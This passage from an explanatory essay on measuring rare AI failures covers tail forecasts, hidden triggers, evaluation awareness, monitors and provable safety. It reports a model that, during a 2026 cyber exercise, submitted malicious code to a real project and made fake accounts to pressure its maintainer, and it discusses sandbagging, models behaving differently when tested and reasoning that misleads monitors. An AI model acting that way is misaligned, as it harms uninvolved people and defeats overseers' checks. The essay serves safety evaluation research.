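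Mixing makes the ratio finite, but it may still be too large for the number of samples. Suppose the server agent has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying data by running a deletion command, and the same chance of doing so by writing a clean-up script with a faulty file pattern. Steering makes the command very common, but the steered agent never writes the faulty pattern on its own. If α is 0.1 and the pattern differs from a correct one by a single word, the faulty script appears at about a tenth of its original rate, or once in 100,000 samples. If the pattern differs by three words, the script appears about once in ten million samples.

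A thousand samples would almost certainly contain no faulty script. The estimate would be about one in 10,000, half the true rate. It would look precise, because repeated batches would give nearly the same answer. Ordinary sampling is slower, but it would find both failures equally often.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. The method regularly shifts the sampling budget towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It should help less with failures that give no early sign, such as a faulty pattern in the last line of a script.

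### How a new kind of failure escapes both methods

Both methods measure risk for the test queries, so their results apply to deployment only if the queries there are similar. They also depend on a judge that labels harm correctly, and the forecast assumes that the tail continues along the same line.

Choosing queries well can make much rarer events measurable. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts by a fixed procedure, keep those with the worst responses, vary them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach events that occur once in a million prompts. They needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model produces extremely long responses. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in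 deployment.

Suppose that in one incident out of 100,000, the monitoring service reports a dead backup system as healthy, and the agent deletes the only copies of the old snapshots. A test with 1,000 incidents has a 99% chance of containing no such false report. The ten highest scores then come from other kinds of mistake, and the line through them doesn't account for this one. In the illustration above, the true failure rate would be about 16 per million instead of the forecast 6. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that observes only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

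Reweighting doesn't help either, because steering changes what the agent does but cannot add a failed backup system to the test incidents. The steered agent may delete snapshots in many of these incidents, and the judge will correctly label the deletions harmless because the backups work. Even if a test included a false report that the backups work, a judge that reads only the agent's record would label the deletion harmless.

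A much larger test would eventually include a false report if the company draws its tests from real incidents, but not if it stages them on a test server where monitoring always works, however many it runs. In the staged case, incidents with false reports are part of the uncovered share, which neither method reduces.

### Tests on real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

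Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or if a rare kind of input is missing from the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that must avoid traps on a grid. The training gives no assurance about kinds of input missing from the large set it uses.

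The shape of a tail is hard to estimate from a small sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of models' responses and estimated the tail index, which is 0 for a Gumbel-like tail and higher for a heavier one. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, and a standard test of fit showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The misleading estimates used the 100 highest scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues used in their fit. Their fit is less prone to this error because it assumes a Gumbel tail instead of estimating the index. Zhou found some support for that assumption. After toxicity probabilities were converted to log-odds, all four models had an index between −0.18 and 0.

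OpenAI has checked forecasts of misbehaviour against a live service, though without extrapolating to rarer failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. An automated grader measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, and the team compared these rates with the rates after release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the observed rates.

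The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfectly faithful simulation. Changes in what users asked mattered less for these releases.

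For failures too rare to appear in the simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky cases more often and correcting for the oversampling, citing both Jones and Angell. They add that this would not be enough if a new model has new tools or abilities whose risks do not show up in old conversations.

### Forecasts and the zero-failure bound

Jones and colleagues argue that other ways of looking for rare failures have gaps too. An ordinary evaluation reveals a risk only if it appears in a test output, so a developer may mistake zero failures for zero risk. A search for prompts that break the model can find failures too unlikely ever to occur, and miss others because it tries the wrong prompts. A forecast also depends on assumptions, but these are known, and the developer can check the forecast against later data.

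This is a good reason to prefer a forecast to a bare count of zero. But the zero-failure bound also avoids treating zero failures as zero risk, and it needs no assumption about the tail. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 3,000 failures per million. In the example with false backup reports, the forecast was 6 per million and the true rate was 16. The forecast is much closer, but it underestimates the risk, which the bound does not do provided that the tests come from real incidents.

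A forecast cannot replace the bound in a guarantee, because it comes without a confidence level; Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. It is more useful as a warning. If near misses suggest that the agent will destroy data within its first week of use, the company has reason to fix it before release, even if every test was clean. A low forecast is weaker evidence, because it will be too low if the tests left out a kind of input. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking elicitation probabilities after release, when the queries come from actual use and the developer can keep updating the forecast.

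## Testing a model that may behave differently in deployment

The zero-failure bound and the forecasts of rare failures both assume that a model responds to an incident in a test as it would in real use. This assumption fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use, or if its unsafe behaviour depends on a condition that is common in real use but almost never occurs in tests.

Suppose the server agent is safe except when a ticket contains a real customer's number, when it deletes old snapshots without checking the backup system. Nearly all test tickets use invented numbers, so the tests rarely trigger this behaviour. The agent may have learned the habit without any intent to deceive, from examples in which real customers wanted their disk space back at once.

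### Why two different models can pass the same tests

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called trigger inputs. A test input is a trigger input with probability ε, and a deployment input is one with probability δ. The loss gap, L, is the unsafe model's average harm on trigger inputs minus its average harm on all other inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1. If the agent destroys data every time it sees a real customer number and never otherwise, L is 1. If it does so in a tenth of those cases, L is 0.1.

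The tester runs m independent tests and estimates the failure rate in deployment. The argument has four steps:

1. The chance that no test contains the trigger is (1−ε)^m. When this happens, the test record gives no information about which model produced it.
2. The two models' failure rates in deployment differ by δL.
3. The tester's estimate has to fall on one side of the midpoint between these two rates. If it falls on the wrong side, it is off by at least δL/2.
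4. If both models were equally likely to begin with, an estimate made without seeing the trigger falls on the wrong side half of the time.

Multiplying these together shows that, for at least one of the two models,

**expected error in the estimated failure rate ≥ (δL/4) × (1−ε)^m**

Suppose one test ticket in a million carries a real customer number (ε = 10⁻⁶), one live ticket in a hundred does (δ = 0.01), L is 1 and the company runs 100,000 tests. Then (1−ε)^m is about 0.905, and the error is at least 0.0025 × 0.905, or about 0.0023, which is 2,300 failures per million uses. The unsafe agent fails 10,000 times per million, while the zero-failure bound after 100,000 clean tests is 30 per million. The bound is correct for test tickets, but the failure rate in deployment is over 300 times the bound.

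The inequality from the first section accounts for this through the density ratio, which is δ/ε = 10,000 for the trigger. Multiplying 30 per million by 10,000 gives a valid bound of 0.3, which is too high to be useful. The company would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

Human testers usually choose what to try next by looking at the model's answers, rather than drawing inputs at random. For these adaptive testers, Srivastava uses a random function to scatter the trigger inputs over all possible inputs, so any input the tester picks is a trigger with probability ε. The worst-case expected error is then at least (εL/4) × (1−mε). With the same numbers, this lower bound is about 0.2 failures per million, ten thousand times smaller than the previous figure.

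The bound is so much lower because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in deployment as in the tests. Srivastava remarks that a large gap between δ and ε then requires privileged information about deployment, and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such a gap can exist if whoever supplies the real inputs holds a secret that the tester lacks. The server example involves no such secret. A tester who thought to try real customer numbers would find the problem at once, so the larger error applies only to a company that keeps drawing from the same pool of test tickets.

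### What a passed test can establish

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes a related claim about alignment, meaning the objectives or rules that govern a model's behaviour in every situation. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as prompt style. If models can be evaluation-aware, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that a model follows one of the policies that comply under those test conditions, and some of those policies may behave badly elsewhere.

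Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with ordinary supervised learning. The model complied perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the input conveyed the same intent only implicitly. Standard training can therefore produce such a model when somebody chooses the examples for that purpose, though the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident.

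Santos-Grueiro also sets a very strict standard of proof, calling alignment verifiable only if no other hypothesis about the model predicts the same test data. Finite tests would struggle to meet this standard even for a model that cannot recognise them, because it could still behave differently on some untested input. Safety guarantees need only a limit on harm, which a company can obtain without knowing a model's objectives if the tests cover the situations that arise in deployment. Evaluation awareness matters because it allows a model's behaviour to depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Adding new topics to the tests then does not help if the model still recognises them as tests.

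*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines the evaluator's limits by describing the model and the evaluator in terms of which inputs each can tell apart. If the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it must answer both the same way, so testing it on both reveals the limitation. If the model makes all of the evaluator's distinctions and some more, it can answer as though it made only the evaluator's, provided it knows how the evaluator perceives the inputs. Passing a test can therefore show that a model makes at least certain distinctions, but never that it makes no others.

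An evaluator who observes only behaviour therefore cannot detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model. Prompting the model harder does not change this, although a more discerning evaluator can catch an imperfect imitation. Mahran's theory leaves open whether a real model could compute a perfect imitation, because perception is the only limit it places on a model's responses.

### The replays of the July incident

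These results concern the worst case. Srivastava notes that they do not imply typical trained models have hidden triggers. The proofs also require the unsafe model to behave exactly like the safe one everywhere else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since published evidence on how some current models behave.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure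 the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the people it targeted as "personas" within the exercise.

The server agent in the earlier example is dangerous because it behaves worse in real use than in tests. Mythos 5 made the reverse mistake and treated real people as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar earlier incidents. The developers of those exercises told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

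Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the worst case, starting from a summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with such a summary and continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

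Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence of harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. Still, the server company should not certify its agent by asking whether it would delete the only copy of a customer's data, because the answers would come from a different distribution of situations than the decisions the agent makes halfway through a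 long task.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task, but say they don't know enough about the model's training to confirm it.

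### How often models recognise a test

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each with a clearly defined target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, the main reason it gave when it stopped short, and how often its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated.

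| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping | Called results fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | scope or harm | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | scope or harm | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | scope or harm | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | scope or harm | under 10% |
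| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | scope or harm | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles | under 10% |

Mythos 5 does not fit the worst case of the two-point argument, because it attacked in most runs. Its behaviour did not depend on a rare trigger, so suitable scenarios were enough to find it without millions of tests. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. If those obstacles are missing in deployment, its failure rate of zero in these tests is weak evidence of what it would do there.

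Models may also suspect that a test is specifically about their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

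The two-point argument applies much more closely to these newer models. They may have learned to stay within the limits of a task, or they may do so mainly when they suspect a test. Either could produce the same clean record in these scenarios, and running more of the same scenarios would not show which explanation is correct.

The two kinds of suspicion can also bias results in opposite directions. A test would overestimate the risk if a model attacked because it believed its surroundings were simulated and expected no harm to follow, and would underestimate the risk if a model refrained from attacking because it suspected an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

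All these rates are based on what models write, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They also come only from cybersecurity exercises, which often contain simulated parts anyway. The rates for customer service or server maintenance could be quite different.

### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

A developer can try to show that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, rather than that it would behave well. Google DeepMind did this in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation. It cites test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

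Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They found several gaps in what the evidence covers:

- The tests of situational awareness are narrow, and the stealth tests overlap, so there is less independent evidence than their number suggests.
- DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test.
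- The safety case does not say whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and other software that it might have in use.
- DeepMind limits the case to "internal deployment" but does not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether the term includes all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities those tasks test when it is deployed.

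Barrett and colleagues also question whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Because this was an accident, it does not directly refute DeepMind's claim about scheming, but it shows that one harmful change can pass through ordinary controls. This weakens the assumption that human oversight would stop a scheming model with only modest stealth.

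According to the reviewers, DeepMind says that the weaknesses it identified are important but that its safety case will hold in the near future. The reviewers praise DeepMind for releasing its tests publicly, but object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they are acceptable. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or intended it only as research.

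One possible reply to the objection about sandbagging is that a model could not fail these tests on purpose without the skills they measure, which are recognising tests and hiding its ability. But giving a few wrong answers may take far less skill than deceiving a company's staff for months, so a model could have enough of both skills to distort the results. Mahran's theory leads to the same difficulty, because concluding from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that it cooperated with the tests.

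### What data the remedies need

More realistic tests bring ε closer to δ. If the server company drew its test tickets at random from the live queue, both would be 0.01, and 300 tests would have a 95% chance of including a real customer number. Sampling this way requires recent records from real use, including the long histories that agents accumulate. An unreleased model has no such records, so the company must use those of an earlier system, as OpenAI did for its release forecasts.

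Agents are harder to test realistically because something has to respond to each action they take. A live system gives realistic responses but puts real people at risk, as the July incident showed, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A simulator is safer, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognised the simulator's responses as fabricated. The company could check its own simulator by mixing test records with live ones and measuring how well another model can tell them apart. If that model succeeds, the agent might also notice the difference, though a failure wouldn't rule out a difference that the model missed.

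Evidence from inside the model does not depend on the trigger appearing in the tests. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals and flags inputs that seem to put it in its unsafe state. Since a probe makes mistakes, Srivastava corrects the share of deployment inputs that it flags:

trigger frequency = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

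Suppose the probe detects 95% of trigger inputs and falsely flags 1% of the others. If trigger inputs make up 1% of deployment inputs, the probe flags 1.94% of all inputs, and the formula correctly gives (0.0194 − 0.01)/0.94 = 0.01.

For this, the company needs access to the model's internals, a sample of real deployment inputs, and a probe with known error rates. The detection rate is the hardest to obtain because measuring it requires labelled examples of the unsafe state, which were missing in the first place. The company could train a model with a similar trigger and measure the detection rate on that model. But if the probe detects only 10% of the real trigger inputs, the same formula gives about 0.001, a tenth of the true frequency. Mahran adds that a probe cannot prove that a distinction is absent if the probe itself merges the internal states involved. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)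 likewise warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Monitoring a model in use avoids the difference between tests and deployment, because it observes deployment itself. It requires complete records and a way to recognise harm. Collecting the right records can be difficult even for a developer. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model might have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity.

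A monitor that relies on the agent's own explanation can also fail when that explanation is wrong but convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Mahran proves that an extra monitor improves detection only if it can distinguish cases that none of the existing monitors can. For the server agent, a second monitor that reads the same reasoning may add nothing, but one that independently checks for other copies of the data would improve detection.

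Monitoring would quickly reveal the server agent's trigger, since one in a hundred live tickets contains a real customer number. But the agent might delete someone's snapshots before the first alarm. To prevent permanent loss, the company would have to hold each deletion until the check is complete or keep the deleted data recoverable.

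## Replacing missing data with a model of the world

Logs, tests and monitors reveal a danger only after something like it has happened somewhere. In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed-safe AI, which tries to avoid this dependence on earlier examples by proving a system safe relative to an explicit model of the world. They assume distribution shift will occur, so they do not want a strong guarantee to depend on deployment resembling the tests.

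### The three components

The proposal places three components around an AI system. A world model describes what can happen next after any action in any state. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable and gives every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no customer loses data. A verifier calculates or bounds this value and produces a certificate that other people can check.

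Under the definition's own coverage condition, the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects. The condition doesn't apply to the AI system, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in building them. The last column applies their levels to the server company:

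| Level | World model | Example for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions implicitly | An agent trained on the operators' log |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the next server readings |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Many candidate diagrams of how disks and backups affect each other |
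| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Diagrams that storage engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A description of the disks derived from their physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The agent never issues a deletion command" |

A simulator at level 1 has the same gaps as its training data, including the unlogged deletion. Level 5 has no gaps, but in the server example, it supports only claims about the agent's own outputs. A proof that the agent never issues a deletion command holds whatever the servers do, but customers could still lose data in some other way. A system can combine levels, with a strict model of its hardware and a looser one of its users.

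Verifiers are also ranked from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are tests, ranging from improvised ones to automated searches for failures. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has not yet covered after a limited time. Level 9 gives a valid upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by one of its co-authors, explains that nobody can rely on the current estimate from an unfinished calculation at level 6 or 7, because the calculation may have missed a whole way of failing.

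Even at level 10, the proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1−ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, the formula gives 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. It doesn't show how to find ε, which plays much the same role as the uncovered share u. If the company estimates ε by observation, the zero-failure bound applies again. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million, the company would need about three million independent steps from real deployment, with the model right in all of them.

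### Proving a deletion safe without data on backup failures

Instead of estimating probabilities, a model can leave them out and use a sound over-approximation, which allows everything the real world can do, and possibly more. Such a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 is correct at 20 and at 49. Where nobody knows how likely an event is, the model can list it as possible, and the verifier must then prove the system safe whether or not the event happens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because an accurate model of a person would be too complex to inspect.

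For the servers, suppose a small program, the gatekeeper, checks every deletion that the agent proposes. It lets a deletion through only if it has just verified two other copies of the same data in separate locations, by reading each copy and comparing it with a stored checksum (a short code calculated from the data). The specification is that no deletion by the agent ever removes the last intact copy of a customer's data. The world model makes three assumptions:

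- Any location can fail at any time, but two never fail in the few seconds between the start of the check and the end of the deletion.
- A copy that passes the check is intact.
- A deletion removes the copy it names and nothing else.

The proof is short:

1. When the gatekeeper approves a deletion, two other copies have passed the check, so both were intact when it read them.
2. At most one of their locations can fail before the deletion is complete.
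3. The deletion itself removes neither copy, so at least one intact copy remains.

The proof holds whether the backup system is down in 10 of every million decisions or in half of them, because it does not use the frequency of backup failures. It also covers the deletion that never appears in the log. If the backup system is down and the snapshots are the only copies left, the gatekeeper cannot find two other copies and blocks the deletion. A false report from the monitoring service does not change this, because the gatekeeper reads the copies themselves. Within this model, the uncovered share is zero, although nobody has ever observed the dangerous case.

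This protection can also block harmless deletions. At the company from the first section that has a single off-site copy, deletions during a backup failure do no harm, but the gatekeeper would block them all. If the disks then fill up and the service stops, that doesn't count as a failure under the specification.

### The list has to be complete

Suppose a software fault damaged a customer's data before the company copied it and calculated the checksums. Both copies match their checksums, so they pass the check, but neither is usable. The last good copy is a snapshot from before the fault, and the gatekeeper allows the agent to delete it. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only if every copy that passes the check is intact.

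The other assumptions can also fail. The junction that caused a Claude Code agent to delete 48,000 files would violate the third. Two locations can fail together if somebody closes the cloud account they share.

How much such a gap matters often depends on whether the faults share a cause, as with the correlated failures in the section on test runs. If one in 1,000 copies that pass the check is corrupt and the faults are independent, both copies will be corrupt in one case out of a million. But if the corruption was already in the original, both copies have it, so both will be corrupt in one case out of 1,000.

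The company cannot fix this by making the model more and more permissive. If the model allows that any copy could be corrupt even after passing the check, no deletion is provably safe, so the gatekeeper blocks them all. A useful model has to rule out some possibilities, and ruling each one out is a claim about the real world that needs evidence.

However, this evidence is easier to collect than data on the dangerous deletion. To test whether copies that pass the check are intact, engineers can restore a random sample of them and open the files, which harms nobody. If 3,000 restored copies are all usable, the share of corrupt ones is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. The world model replaces one dangerous experiment with several harmless ones and an argument for combining their results. That argument can be wrong. The three-feature model in the section on offline reinforcement learning also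 combined harmless observations, and it wrongly predicted that deleting snapshots during a backup failure was safe. But the world model's assumptions are written down, so a storage engineer can read them and notice what is missing.

### Whether the problem has been solved or moved

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length from a critique by Andrew Dickson (2024), who objects that proofs of this kind "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had none for the landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have made the software fail. Dickson adds that a prover would need detailed data about the starting state of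 the relevant parts of the world, and expects guarantees to hold only over short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test Python programs, and supports formal verification as one method among several. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds concludes that if you verify an AI system against a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

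The server company used to lack examples of a deletion, and now it needs a complete list of the ways copies can be lost. This is progress if the list is easier to obtain than the examples. Storage engineers know a great deal about how copies are lost, much of it from accidents at other companies, while the operators' log will never contain the deletion. Threat modelling would produce much the same list. The proof cannot detect omissions from the list, but it adds a check that the gatekeeper's rule is sufficient for everything on it. For instance, it would show that verifying a single copy is not enough, because that copy could be lost just before the deletion takes effect.

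Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This is a serious obstacle to proving something about the model's weights, but much less of one for the gatekeeper, because the proof above concerns a short program and does not involve the agent's weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing instead, since every test-based bound in earlier sections depended on similar assumptions. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That argument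 is weaker, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover the harmful consequences of every output it permits. A system can also cause accidents, such as deleting a last copy, without predicting anything accurately.

### What over-approximation can and cannot answer

The paper *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model. Its main reply is that the model can be conservative instead of precise, which also removes the need for complete data about the starting state. In its example, a verifier could screen DNA orders for dangerous viruses by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the order if any pair might let the virus into a cell. This would not require simulating a whole human body, which Dickson's critique supposes is necessary,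 but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The reply works for quantities that nobody can measure exactly, such as how often backups fail or how strongly two proteins bind. It doesn't help with a mechanism the model lacks. For example, a check for viruses entering cells is not designed to find a sequence that codes for a toxin. The specification Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for DNA synthesis does include toxic chemicals, but somebody still has to add the mechanism to the model, as with the corrupted backup.

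The computer scientist Tom Dietterich stated the general objection in a comment that the defence also quotes: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argued that such a proof would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. The defence replies that a specification only has to define the states the system must not enter, not everything people value. Such a specification is easier to write, but a forbidden state such as "no intact copy remains" can still come about through a cause that nobody listed, so narrowing the specification doesn't resolve Dietterich's point about unfamiliar causes.

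### Short horizons and a fallback controller

Dickson expects guarantees to hold only over short periods, but according to the defence, short periods may be enough. It describes the "black-box simplex" architecture, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler baseline controller can take over. The verifier only has to check, a few steps ahead, that the system will remain in a state from which the baseline controller can bring it back to safety. It does not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run.

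On the servers, the AI agent is the advanced controller. The baseline controller is a simple program that stops all new writing to the disk and pages an engineer. Suppose this takes ten minutes and, according to the world model, a disk never fills by more than 1 GB a minute, whatever the agent does. The baseline controller can then prevent a full disk as long as 10 GB are free when it takes over. If the company checks every minute and looks two minutes ahead, it should switch controllers as soon as less than 12 GB are free. If the limit of 1 GB a minute is correct, this deals with the runaway process from the section on pessimism, which filled the disk faster than the agent could free space.

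The architecture suits dangers that build up gradually. Deleting the last copy of something, however, takes a single step, and no controller can undo it. A controller that looks two minutes ahead prevents the deletion only if its model shows that the copy is the last one.

Short horizons also do little about errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier. But if every proof uses the same model, a hundred guarantees of 10,000 steps each have the same combined error as one guarantee of a million steps, and the lower limit on the probability of safety is still 37%. Renewing the guarantee helps only if the company has learned something about the model since the last one.

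### Can a monitor notice a missing danger in time?

The company could learn this from a run-time monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model allows and switches the system to its fallback if the two differ. The defence gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation, but a monitor could detect that the real ball was behaving differently from the simulated one.

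For the server agent, the result depends on what the missing danger looks like before it does damage:

| Danger missing from the model | First observation that contradicts the model | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Another team's clean-up job removes backup copies one by one | A copy disappears although its location has not failed | Yes, if the monitor counts copies often enough |
| A process writes 3 GB a minute | The disk fills faster than 1 GB a minute | Only if about 33 GB were free at the start |
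| A deletion follows a junction into another folder | Files disappear from that folder | No, because this is already the harm |
| Both backup copies contain damaged data | An engineer tries to restore the data and fails | No, possibly months too late |

The fallback may act too late for the process that writes 3 GB a minute. The monitor detects the process within a minute, but the baseline controller needs ten more minutes, during which the process can write another 30 GB. The switching point of 12 GB came from the same faulty model. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the backup system rely on weaker assumptions than the main one. For the servers, this could mean designing the fallback around the hardware's maximum write speed.

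A monitor may have little time to stop an agent. In the junction incident, the agent deleted nearly 480 files a second, so it would have deleted several hundred even if a monitor had stopped it after one second.

Over-approximation also makes monitoring less effective, because the more a model allows, the fewer observations can contradict it. If a model allows backups to fail at any time, fifty failures in a row are consistent with it, so a monitor based on it would not raise an alarm. The company can reduce this problem by running a second monitor based on a narrower model of normal operation. This monitor can raise alarms without being part of the proof.

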